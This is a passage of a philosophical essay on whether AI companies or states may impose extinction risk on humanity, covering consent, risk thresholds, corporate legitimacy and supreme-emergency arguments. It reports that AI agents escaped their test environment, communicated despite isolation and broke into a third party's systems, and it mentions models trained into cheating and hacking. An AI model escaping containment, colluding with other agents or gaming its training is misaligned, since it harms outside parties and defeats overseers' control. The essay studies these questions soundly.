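On the *ex ante* view, building AGI is acceptable only if the gamble is fair to each person. A dying woman of 80 might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure, but a healthy girl of 8 has much more to lose. Frick's view gives priority to the person with the strongest claim, so the builder can't justify the gamble by averaging their prospects.

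The view also fails to distinguish a risk of extinction from independent risks of death, because it considers only each person's own prospects. If everyone on Earth had an independent 10% chance of dying, about 800 million people would almost certainly die and the rest would live. With a 10% chance of extinction, probably nobody would die, but everybody might. Each person's prospects are the same in both gambles. On the *ex post* view the gambles differ, because the survivors' gains in the first can be weighed against the victims' losses, whereas extinction leaves no survivors and nobody who has gained anything.

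### What a one in ten chance amounts to

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence do what people want.

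The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, Common Dreams reports. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, claims that the top AI leaders privately expect an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance of extinction, but this is weak evidence because he doesn't say which leaders told him. Daily Maverick quotes his complaint that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent".

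A 10% chance of extinction means a 1 in 10 chance of death for each person, and about 800 million expected deaths. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets the tolerable limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". The table spreads each chance of extinction evenly over ten years so that it can be compared with this annual limit.

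| Chance of extinction within ten years | Annual risk to each person | Multiple of HSE's limit | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 45 | 221 | 1.6 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 95 | 105 | 800 million |
| 1% | 1 in 995 | 10 | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 8 million |

HSE puts the average risk of death from all causes, over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100 a year. If Hubinger is right, AI roughly doubles it. HSE also considers the risk of an industrial accident that could kill fifty or more people intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. At 1 in 95 a year, extinction would be about fifty times as likely as that limit allows, and it would kill 160 million times as many people as an accident that killed fifty.

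Hubinger's figure covers the whole industry, so a single company could say its own share is smaller. If six companies contributed equally and independently to a 10% risk, each would contribute about 1.7%, which is still over 17 times HSE's limit for individuals.

HSE calls its limits guidelines and allows activities above them for exceptional reasons. It devised its large-accident criterion for major industrial sites, not for new technologies. Still, HSE normally regards a risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says operators must reduce such a risk almost regardless of cost. The fifty-death figure came from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers, not the plants' owners, judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

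The comparison is only as reliable as the estimates, which are guesses. Hubinger and Hinton know the field well, but neither can check his figure against past extinctions. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and worries instead about the people who control today's technology. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction below 0.1% over ten years can consistently say that AI development is within HSE's limit for individuals.

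Doubt about the estimates does not favour the builder, though. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a company calculates that its AI has a 0.01% chance of killing everyone, but outsiders think there is a 5% chance that its reasoning is badly mistaken and the true figure is 10%. For them the risk is about 0.5%, fifty times what the company calculated. Hansson also describes checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say that he knows it isn't loaded, but he would no longer say so if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger.

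### The case for going ahead

The best defence of AGI builders is that people are dying anyway. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them.

A fairly small benefit can outweigh a 10% risk if all we count is how long people now alive can expect to live. Someone with 40 years left would lose four of them on average, so she breaks even if AI gives her about four and a half extra years when things go well (0.9 × 44.4 ≈ 40). If it gives her another century, the gamble is very good for her. HSE's limits seem too strict here, because they were meant for activities like running a chemical plant, which don't lengthen the lives of people nearby.

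Building AGI later is a third option, besides building it now or never. If waiting ten years would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, it would save 640 million expected lives. But if AI would have ended all deaths immediately, about 600 million people would die because of the delay, so the two options are nearly equal. If AI would have prevented only half of those deaths, waiting is clearly better. If ten years of safety work would cut the risk only to 5%, waiting would save 400 million expected lives and could easily be the worse option. The case for building AGI now therefore depends on how much AI would improve medicine and how little waiting would reduce the risk, and people are guessing about both.

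This arithmetic also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, whereas a delay would not. People who give those generations great weight will accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk.

The comparison with surgery is least convincing on consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but the builder of AGI imposes the risk on everyone, including those who refuse it. The builder can fairly reply that a ban also decides for everyone, including dying patients who want to take the chance. Neither building AGI nor banning it lets each person choose, which is a reason to care about how the decision is made as well as how good the gamble is.

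Builders also argue that someone else would build AGI if they didn't. The week Coxon resigned, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. The argument works if one company's launch replaces a more dangerous one. If a careful company launches with a 10% risk and thereby prevents a launch with a 20% risk, everyone is safer. But if the rival launches anyway, the careful company has only added to the risk.

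Barnett's test, described earlier, was whether companies that want restraint lobby for measures that slow everyone down. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company may have honest objections to a particular bill, but one that opposes outside checks is less convincing when it says competition leaves it no choice.

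### What people have said about it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable.

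This is the most direct evidence of refusal, but it comes from an organization that wants a ban, and it covers one country. The 64% also combines people who would never accept superintelligence with people who would accept it once it was proved safe. Both groups reject developing it now, since no company claims to have such a proof.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed or disagreed that AI requires regulation, and average support was strong in all seven countries. They then showed people pairs of imaginary policies that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose policies that put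 safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first.

The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. AI executives may underestimate how cautious the public is if they resemble these respondents. But the policies concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so we can't infer from the survey how many people would accept a risk of extinction in return for cures.

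In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit building or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. Even if it became law, it would not represent people in other countries. The Daily Maverick columnist wants the public to vote on AI but admits that he does not know what the ballot question should be.

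So neither the builders of AGI nor their opponents can claim that the public has decided in their favor. This is a bigger problem for the builders, because they need the public's permission and silence doesn't count as permission.

### Harm to people outside the laboratories

Some of this risk has already materialized. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. OpenAI afterwards paused parts of its work on its most advanced models.

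Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. Nozick's approach handles its loss well, since OpenAI can identify the victim and pay for the damage. Frick's approach has more difficulty. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that if we judge a risky practice only by people's prospects beforehand, we can't explain why the people it later harms should be compensated. If OpenAI's testing was a fair gamble for everyone in advance, then on that view Hugging Face was just unlucky, but most people would say OpenAI still owes it something.

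A builder's claim that it imposes only a small risk depends partly on its ability to contain its systems, and in this case containment failed. The break-in was still far less serious than extinction, and it doesn't show that Hubinger's 10% figure is right.

### Whether builders may complain if someone stops them

If building AGI wrongs people, perhaps a builder can't object when somebody stops it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), says that a person is *liable* to defensive harm if she is morally responsible for an unjustified threat to others and harming her is a necessary and proportionate way to prevent it. Harming her then doesn't wrong her, and she has no complaint. Applied to the shutdown case, the argument would be:

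1. The rival is about to expose everyone to a serious threat of death.
2. The threat is unjustified.
3. The rival is responsible for it, because it chose to build the AI and knew of the danger.
4. Disabling its computers is a necessary and proportionate way to prevent the launch.
5. So disabling them does not wrong the rival.

Good intentions don't exempt the rival from liability. In one of McMahan's examples, a careful driver keeps her car in good condition, but a freak accident sends it towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to defensive force because she chose to drive, knowing that cars occasionally go out of control, whereas the pedestrian did nothing to create the danger.

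However, the driver is liable because her car really is heading for someone. If the rival's AI has a 10% chance of being lethal, then nine times out of ten the rival is like a driver whose car would have stayed on the road. The intervener can answer that we may take a drunk man's keys even if he would probably have got home safely, because the risk he is about to impose is unjustified and losing his keys does him little harm. That seems right, and it supports the first premise without requiring certainty that the AI is lethal. The argument then also depends on the second premise, since a builder who could show that the gamble was fair to everyone would not be like the drunk man.

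Even if the rival is liable, most of the people the shutdown affects are not. A hospital training a system to read scans has threatened nobody, and neither has the patient waiting for the result. They can still object to the shutdown, and the intervener needs another justification for any harm it does them. The liability argument supports stopping one dangerous launch much better than it supports stopping all large AI training for years.

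It also leaves open who may do the stopping. In an emergency this often doesn't matter, because any passer-by may take the drunk man's keys. But the passer-by may not then decide who in the town can drive. If he has been drinking too and means to drive, the passengers can also object to him, however drunk the first driver was. Likewise, the laboratory in the shutdown case is liable to be stopped on the same grounds as its rival if its own AI also poses an unjustified threat.

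## Whether a company or a state can act for all humanity

A passer-by who takes a drunk man's car keys needs no special authority, because she is making one small decision about one person, and the police can take over within the hour. Someone who launches a superintelligence, or stops everyone else from building one, makes a decision for everybody that may last for decades, so they need a better explanation of why they had the right to make it.

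Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025).

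This concession doesn't settle whether he has standing. Nobody elects surgeons or trustees either, but they may make serious decisions for other people because a patient, a will or a court has given them that role. A company could claim that something similar gives it the right to act for humanity.

### A mission and a trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that must pursue a stated public good as well as profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, saying that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity.

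A fiduciary, such as a trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance, must put another person's interests first. Someone entitled to appoint the trustee did so, and a court can remove him if he abuses the role. Humanity appointed neither company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic promises in the prospectus for its stock market listing to balance profit and its public purpose with "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". If Anthropic is right about how powerful AI will become, that means everyone. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, so a farmer in Kenya whose interests are supposed to count has no way to make the directors consider them.

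The mission lets directors turn down profitable work they think is dangerous, and Anthropic warns investors that this may happen. This makes the company more likely to honestly weigh other people's interests, which was one of Raz's conditions for authority. But nobody can gain authority over strangers just by promising to use it for their good.

Anthropic has also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission from investors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it can elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. On most other shareholder matters, Anthropic's seven founders together have 50.1% of the votes, however many shares the public buys.

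By the time Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it had chosen the first trustees, who were to elect their successors. The trust therefore makes the company less answerable to investors without making it answerable to the people its AI might harm. The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from some stock exchange rules on independent directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

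Legal control can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, thought something similar could happen there. Trustees can protect humanity's interests only if they can overcome opposition from employees and investors who would lose a great deal of money.

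### Competence

Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This may be a good reason for them to run Anthropic, but using it to justify deciding for humanity would face Estlund's objection that being right doesn't give someone authority over others.

The founders' expertise is also narrower than the decision. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing how many years of medical progress to give up for a safer launch, or who should bear the risk. Even on technical matters, developers can get things badly wrong. Explaining to CNN in September 2026 why some AI agents go rogue, Amodei said developers had found that they had "by mistake" included training environments that encouraged models to cheat and hack, according to Mint's *'World has to work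 together...'*.

Rival laboratories can make the same claim. If competence gave the best laboratory authority over the others, the laboratories would first have to agree which was best, and each has an interest in the answer. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, Amodei believes that being the best at building the technology entitles him to a leading say in its direction. That goes beyond what he has said, and his remarks about governments suggest a more modest view. But he continues to build the technology while he waits for governments to act, so his company still decides a great deal.

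### Customers and the case against voting

A clip of the *60 Minutes* interview circulated again in November 2026. Townhall (2026), a conservative American website, mistook it for a new interview and replied that nobody had elected Amodei or Altman, and that nobody should have. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People fear new things, so a society that voted on every invention would probably stop advancing.
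2. Most voters can't foresee what an invention will be good for.
3. Companies already answer to customers, who reward useful products, and to a government that regulates the effects.
4. So innovation should not be put to a vote.

This argument is convincing for most inventions. Few people think the dishwasher should have required a public vote, and people who disliked it didn't have to buy one. About 300,000 businesses were using Anthropic's AI by late 2025, which is good evidence that they found it useful.

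But a business that buys AI to answer its letters is judging whether the service is worth the price. It has no particular reason to consider risks to people outside the sale. Customers also can't punish a company for a bad gamble until it has gone wrong, and then only if they survive.

The second premise also counts against executives. Townhall says that nobody, including voters, can see far into the future. If so, a few executives shouldn't take an irreversible step based on their own forecast.

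Townhall also accepts that democracy belongs in decisions about "who holds power and how far that power reaches". If superintelligence would give whoever controls it great power over everyone else, deciding to build it is partly a decision about who holds power, and by Townhall's own principle voters should have a say in it.

### Asking a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a document that describes how they should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to find out what the public would put in one. They invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants proposed principles and voted on each other's. Researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on Anthropic's.

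*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that about half of the public's constitution overlapped with the company's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

So a company can ask the public, and asking can change the answer. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution of 79 pages. Abiri notes that it doesn't refer to the experiment, and concludes that the company ignored the evidence that public input works. That is a little quick, because the experiment could have influenced the authors without being mentioned. His main objection would stand even if they had copied the public's version word for word. Spelled out, it is:

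1. By publishing its rules, a company lets people see what it has decided.
2. By consulting people, it learns what they would prefer.
3. In both cases, the company remains free to do something else.
4. Authorization requires that someone else could have refused, and that the company would have had to accept the refusal.
5. So neither publishing rules nor consulting people gives the company authorization.

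The thousand Americans had no legal power to make a binding decision, and nobody outside the United States took part. These problems matter more than the small number of participants. Twelve jurors can send a man to prison because the law governs how they are chosen and makes their verdict binding.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution limits the company by telling Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic wrote this limit and can change it. The constitution also doesn't fully cover some models built for specialized uses, and the company told *Time* that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it.

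In his article on AI legitimacy, Abiri argues that thoughtfulness doesn't confer democratic authority. He is answering an objection he expects, that somebody has to decide and Anthropic at least decides thoughtfully. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that a company's authority doesn't come from the consent of the people it governs, however fair its procedures are.

A defender of Anthropic could object that no existing body could give the authorization Abiri wants. Abiri agrees, and offers his proposal for public constitution-writing as only one possible remedy. Since the models need some instructions, the lack of such a body makes it harder to blame Anthropic for writing a constitution by itself, but it doesn't mean the company may do whatever such a body might have allowed.

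Obsolete makes the more basic objection that the exercise asked the thousand Americans how they wanted an AI to behave, but not whether companies should try to build AGI. It compares the exercise to market research and argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all.

Obsolete also claims that the public would never vote for machines meant to replace its labour. No country has held such a vote, and the result might depend on how much people expected to gain in income and medicine. But the complaint doesn't rely on this prediction, because people who were allowed to choose only minor details have not agreed to the larger change, even if they would have liked the result.

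### Offers to submit to governments

A company might avoid most of these problems by accepting the authority of someone better placed to decide. In June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block the deployment of unsafe AI "in a narrow way", according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). If Congress created such a power and the government used it carefully, a company whose product passed would have a much better claim to release it in America. A rule about deployment would still not cover the harm a dangerous model can do during training or testing.

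In an interview that CBS broadcast on 13 September 2026, Amodei said it had always been "very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and that he agreed with people who asked why governments weren't doing it. When the interviewer asked if he would give the technology up to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports his worry that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He suggested that several democratically elected governments might have "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", though he wasn't sure about handing the technology over.

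Amodei returned to the subject on 25 November, after Axios reported that some at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually let superintelligent AI make certain decisions. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will, and said legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* reports his view that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination".

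He was writing about whether AI should govern people, but the principle is hard to limit to that question. Amodei's case for continuing to build is a security argument that "the wrong people" will control the technology if Anthropic and others go too slowly. If security can't justify putting an AI in charge without a legitimate process, it is not obvious why it should justify exposing everyone to a risk of extinction without one. Amodei could fairly reply that refusing to build would also leave people under somebody's unauthorized power, perhaps a dictator's, but that consequence would not give him a mandate to build.

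Timing is also a problem. Obsolete quotes him as saying that joint governance would be "the work of years", but notes that he expects very powerful AI as soon as 2027. A company that accepts oversight only after it has made the main decisions is offering much less than it seems to. And as long as Anthropic judges which combination of governments is the right one, it is choosing who will have authority over it.

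Still, the offer has value because it gives governments a public commitment to hold the company to, and it would be unfair to treat Anthropic as if it had refused all control. But if no government takes up the offer, Anthropic doesn't yet have permission, even though it asked sincerely.

### Whether a state does better

A democratic government differs from Anthropic in that voters can remove it, courts can overrule it, and the law gives it a right to coerce people who disagree. If Congress banned training runs above a certain size, American companies would have to obey even if they thought the ban was foolish.

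Government inaction doesn't give companies this authority. When CBS interviewed Amodei in 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety. American companies had their government's permission only in the sense that it hadn't forbidden their work.

An election also gives a government only a limited mandate, mainly for decisions that its successor can reverse. Many countries require more than a simple majority to amend the constitution, partly because an amendment restricts later majorities. An irreversible step with AI could restrict them far more, so an ordinary election victory seems too weak a mandate for it, even if it affected only the country's own citizens.

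A government has no mandate from foreigners. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows why this matters. In February 2026 the department demanded to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company, and Anthropic sued. By several accounts, American forces still used Claude when they attacked Iran, including to help identify targets.

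Abiri thinks Anthropic resisted a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but that the use of AI to choose bombing targets shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage. He would leave such questions to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. A vote in Congress would have given Americans more say. The all-affected principle would also give a say to the Iranians being bombed, who had no influence over the department or the company and would have had none over the vote.

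An autocracy lacks a mandate even from its own citizens. It may be popular, but people who can't safely oppose it have no way to show that their support is free. It can still have standing to protest against a dangerous launch abroad, because its people would die in an extinction like everyone else, and if their government doesn't object on their behalf, perhaps nobody else will do so effectively. That standing doesn't entitle it to decide, for its own people or anyone else, that a launch should go ahead.

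Amodei's preferred coalition of democracies would represent more people than any one of its members, but perhaps fewer than the phrase suggests. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 1.1 billion people, or 13% of humanity. Adding India would raise this to about 31%. Adding China too would raise it to nearly half, but China's government has no electoral mandate. A coalition therefore has to choose between including only governments that can speak for their citizens and including most of the people affected.

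| | Company | Democracy | Autocracy | Coalition of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave it authority | Its owners, over the business | Its citizens | Nobody in a free vote | Its member states |
| Who can remove the decision-makers | Shareholders, or trustees if it has them | Voters | Mostly rivals inside the regime | Members' own governments |
| Whom it may coerce | Nobody | People in its territory, within the law | Disputed even at home | Members, on terms they accepted |
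| What say outsiders have | What the company chooses to give | Little | Little | More, if they can join |
| Knowledge of frontier AI | High | Relies partly on companies | Relies partly on companies | Pooled, but often second-hand |
| Speed | Fast | Usually slow | Can be fast | Usually slowest |

The company does best on knowledge and speed but worst on the criteria most directly relevant to standing. The coalition has nearly the opposite strengths. It could improve its knowledge by hiring experts, but a company can't gain authority over everyone else by hiring people. Speeding up the coalition would be harder, because the time it spends winning agreement is part of what makes its decision more legitimate.

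Amodei has also said that no single decision-maker should settle how much autonomy AI systems get. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he would divide such decisions between governments, society, companies and individuals, depending on the use. Dividing them this way works for medical software or driverless cars, which countries can treat differently. But a single launch of a superintelligence could kill everyone, so somebody has to be able to forbid such a launch everywhere.

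### Refraining, warning, building and coercing

An actor without the right to decide for everyone can still do a good deal. Anthropic, for example, needs no mandate from humanity to stop its own training runs or turn down a customer. According to CBS News' *Full interview*, Amodei defended the company's refusal by saying that the uses the Pentagon wanted were "contrary to American values". He claimed more than he needed to, because speaking for American values requires some standing among Americans, and he only had to speak for his company to decline work it thinks is wrong.

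The government has a stronger complaint if it has no alternative supplier, because a company's refusal then works like a veto. Abiri reports that the military kept using Claude partly because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. Even so, a company that refuses new work leaves the government free to build its own system, whereas one that sabotaged the government's other systems would not.

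Warnings are easy to defend too, because the people who hear them still decide what to do. Jacob Coxon didn't need anyone's vote to say that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Some critics suspect that Amodei's warnings are good for business. That is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't affect his right to make them. The exception is a warning that reveals how to make something dangerous, because publishing it can itself be an irreversible act, as with the hydrogen bomb article.

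Whether an actor has the right to build a dangerous system depends on how far the harm could reach, which is also how Yudkowsky sorts dangerous products. If a system could kill everyone on Earth, permission from a national regulator is not enough. A government could not solve this by nationalizing the company, because people in other countries would face the same risk and still have no say.

Coercion needs the strongest justification. The laboratory in the shutdown case may switch off its own AI, publish its evidence against the rival, and ask its government to intervene. The government may have the authority to do so if the rival is in the same country. None of this entitles the laboratory to disable the rival's computers itself. If the rival is abroad, even the laboratory's government normally has no right to disable them. States do claim a right to use force against foreign attackers without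 their consent. To claim a similar right, the laboratory would have to argue from the danger the rival poses, since neither its mission nor its expertise gives it any authority over the rival.

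## Supreme emergency and necessity as reasons to act without consent

The laboratory in the shutdown case could stop seeking a mandate and argue that the danger itself permits it to act. Almost everyone accepts this kind of argument on a small scale. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. She may do this without permission, although she owes the owner for the damage. The laboratory would say it is doing much the same for eight billion people.

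### Walzer and the bombing of German cities

The best-known version of this argument for whole countries is in the political theorist Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thinks leaders may break even the rule against deliberately killing civilians in a supreme emergency, when a danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Neither the imminent loss of a border province nor possible enslavement in thirty years would qualify, because the first is not terrible enough and the second is not imminent.

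Walzer's main example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities. After France fell in 1940, Britain could attack Germany only with bombers. They could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that even among the planes that attacked their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it. So Britain had to either bomb cities or give up its offensive. By early 1942, its crews had orders to aim at built-up areas instead of docks or factories. The bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

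Walzer describes the decision as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil", a Nazi victory. He thinks leaders could make this wager if they had studied the case closely, taken the best available advice and looked for alternatives, and if their fear was neither hysterical nor self-serving. In his view the emergency lasted from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. By mid-1942 the Soviet Union was inflicting enormous losses on the German army, the United States had entered the war, and Winston Churchill acknowledged that there were other ways to win. The raids continued, and most of their victims died after the emergency ended. Walzer thinks it was wrong to kill them even if it shortened the war and saved lives overall.

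Churchill also claimed popular support. He said that if Londoners could vote on a treaty to stop the bombing of all cities, an overwhelming majority would refuse. Walzer cites a 1941 poll in which about three-quarters of people in some barely bombed rural areas wanted reprisal raids, but only 45% in central London did. The poll wasn't about a treaty, but it suggests that Churchill misjudged how Londoners would have voted.

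Work begun because of an emergency can also continue after the emergency ends. Many of the scientists who urged America to build an atomic bomb were refugees who feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress, but by then they no longer controlled the project, and America used the bomb against Japan. AI companies that justify their work by pointing to a more dangerous rival therefore need a way to find out whether the rival is close, and they need to be able to stop if it isn't.

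### Whether a company could invoke it

Walzer reserves his exemption for political communities. He holds that an individual may not kill bystanders to save her own life, but he is inclined to think, "though not without hesitation and worry", that leaders may do so to save their people. He admits he isn't sure why. His best answer is that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but not in one where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred. The number of lives at stake can't be the only reason, since a large nation would then have more rights than a small one. *‘Supreme Emergencies’, ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* defends him against the charge of valuing communities above people by arguing that communities matter because they are important to their members.

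The philosopher Daniel Statman thinks Walzer's supreme emergency exemption has no moral basis. Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, sets out Statman's argument with an example. A large, evil state is about to exterminate a small, decent one, which can save itself only by using weapons of mass destruction that would kill more innocent people than it has citizens. The exemption seems to allow this, so it can't be justified as the lesser evil. Statman thinks it is better understood as a kind of self-defence, where the number of attackers hardly matters. But the large state's children and street cleaners aren't responsible for the attack, so self-defence doesn't justify killing them either.

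Benbaji replies that murders committed in the belief that the victims have no moral worth are worse than other killings, so the small state may be preventing a greater evil even if more people die. This wouldn't help the laboratory much, because an AI that killed everyone by accident would not express anyone's contempt for the victims. But the laboratory doesn't need this argument. Extinction would kill everybody, including the people whom the shutdown would harm, so if the danger is certain, comparing the numbers entirely favors the laboratory's case.

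For the same reason, the laboratory can avoid another of Statman's objections. He says that the United States would be wrong to redirect an asteroid from New York to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers. But if the asteroid would otherwise kill everyone, the Libyans have much less reason to complain.

A company can therefore argue that human extinction is at least as terrible as anything Walzer had in mind. He would presumably agree. In a later essay, quoted by Calder in *Walzer and War*, he calls the death of a community a loss greater than any we can imagine "except for the destruction of humanity itself". But Walzer is writing about leaders who have a duty to protect their countrymen. They may sacrifice themselves to keep their hands clean, but they may not sacrifice their countrymen. A chief executive has no countrymen to whom he or she owes that duty. *Even Dirtier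 Hands in War* also reads Walzer as requiring that the state be a victim of aggression, and the company's rival isn't attacking anyone.

Toner (2005), in *Just war and the supreme emergency exemption*, argues against Walzer that if political communities may kill innocent people in a supreme emergency, then so may individuals. Toner considers this implication a serious problem for the doctrine and hopes that many readers will find it unacceptable. A company could accept the implication and claim the exemption for itself, but it would then have to allow the same claim to an employee who sabotaged the company's AI because she thought it was lethal.

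The philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher extends the exemption to terrorism that averts disasters such as genocide, but only if it is a last resort, proportionate to the danger, and publicly declared. The secret plan in the shutdown case would fail the requirement of public declaration, at least until the laboratory announced what it was doing.

However, these writers are all discussing the killing of innocent people, and the shutdown injures nobody, so a smaller emergency should be enough to permit it. This weakens the objection to the shutdown itself, but it doesn't make the laboratory the right party to carry it out. Churchill's Norwegian plan had a similar problem. In 1939 he proposed mining neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore, and he described Britain as the "virtual mandatory" of the League of Nations, defending small countries that Germany would attack next.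 Walzer points out that the League had given Britain no such mandate. He says the Norwegians may have failed to see the danger, but they had a right to judge it for themselves.

### Doing right and still wronging someone

People who appeal to an emergency may be claiming any of three things. A *justified* act is the right thing to do in the circumstances. An *excused* act is wrong, but the actor doesn't deserve blame, perhaps because she was terrified or someone forced her. An actor with *dirty hands* does the right thing but still wrongs someone by doing it.

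Other people may help someone whose act is justified, and normally shouldn't resist her, but they may resist someone who merely has an excuse. Even if the laboratory's staff were so frightened that we should forgive them for the shutdown, the rival would still be entitled to defend its computers, and governments would still be entitled to intervene.

Dirty hands are harder to make sense of. In his original 1973 article, Walzer described a leader who orders the torture of a suspected terrorist to prevent bombings that would probably kill hundreds of people. Another example was a decent politician who wins an election by promising school construction contracts to a corrupt local boss. *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Walzer later accepted dirty hands only when a community's survival was at stake.

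Kai Nielsen thinks the idea of dirty hands is a confusion. If every option is bad, he says, the leader should choose the least bad one, and she may feel guilty afterwards without being guilty. Absolutists also deny that anyone can rightly have dirty hands, because they think some acts, such as killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences. Walzer holds that the victims' rights remain in full force even when leaders override them. Nicholas Parkin treats supreme emergencies as moral tragedies.

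Feinberg's example of the hiker suggests that we can keep much of what Walzer wants without the paradox. She was right to break in and need not feel guilty, but she still owes the owner for his door and furniture because they were his. Similarly, after even a fully justified shutdown, the laboratory would have to compensate the hospitals and companies whose work it stopped, give an honest account of what it did, and hand control of the system to whoever had a better claim to it. If it refused to meet these obligations because it had saved the world, it would be treating other people's rights as if they had disappeared.

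### Where the threshold lies

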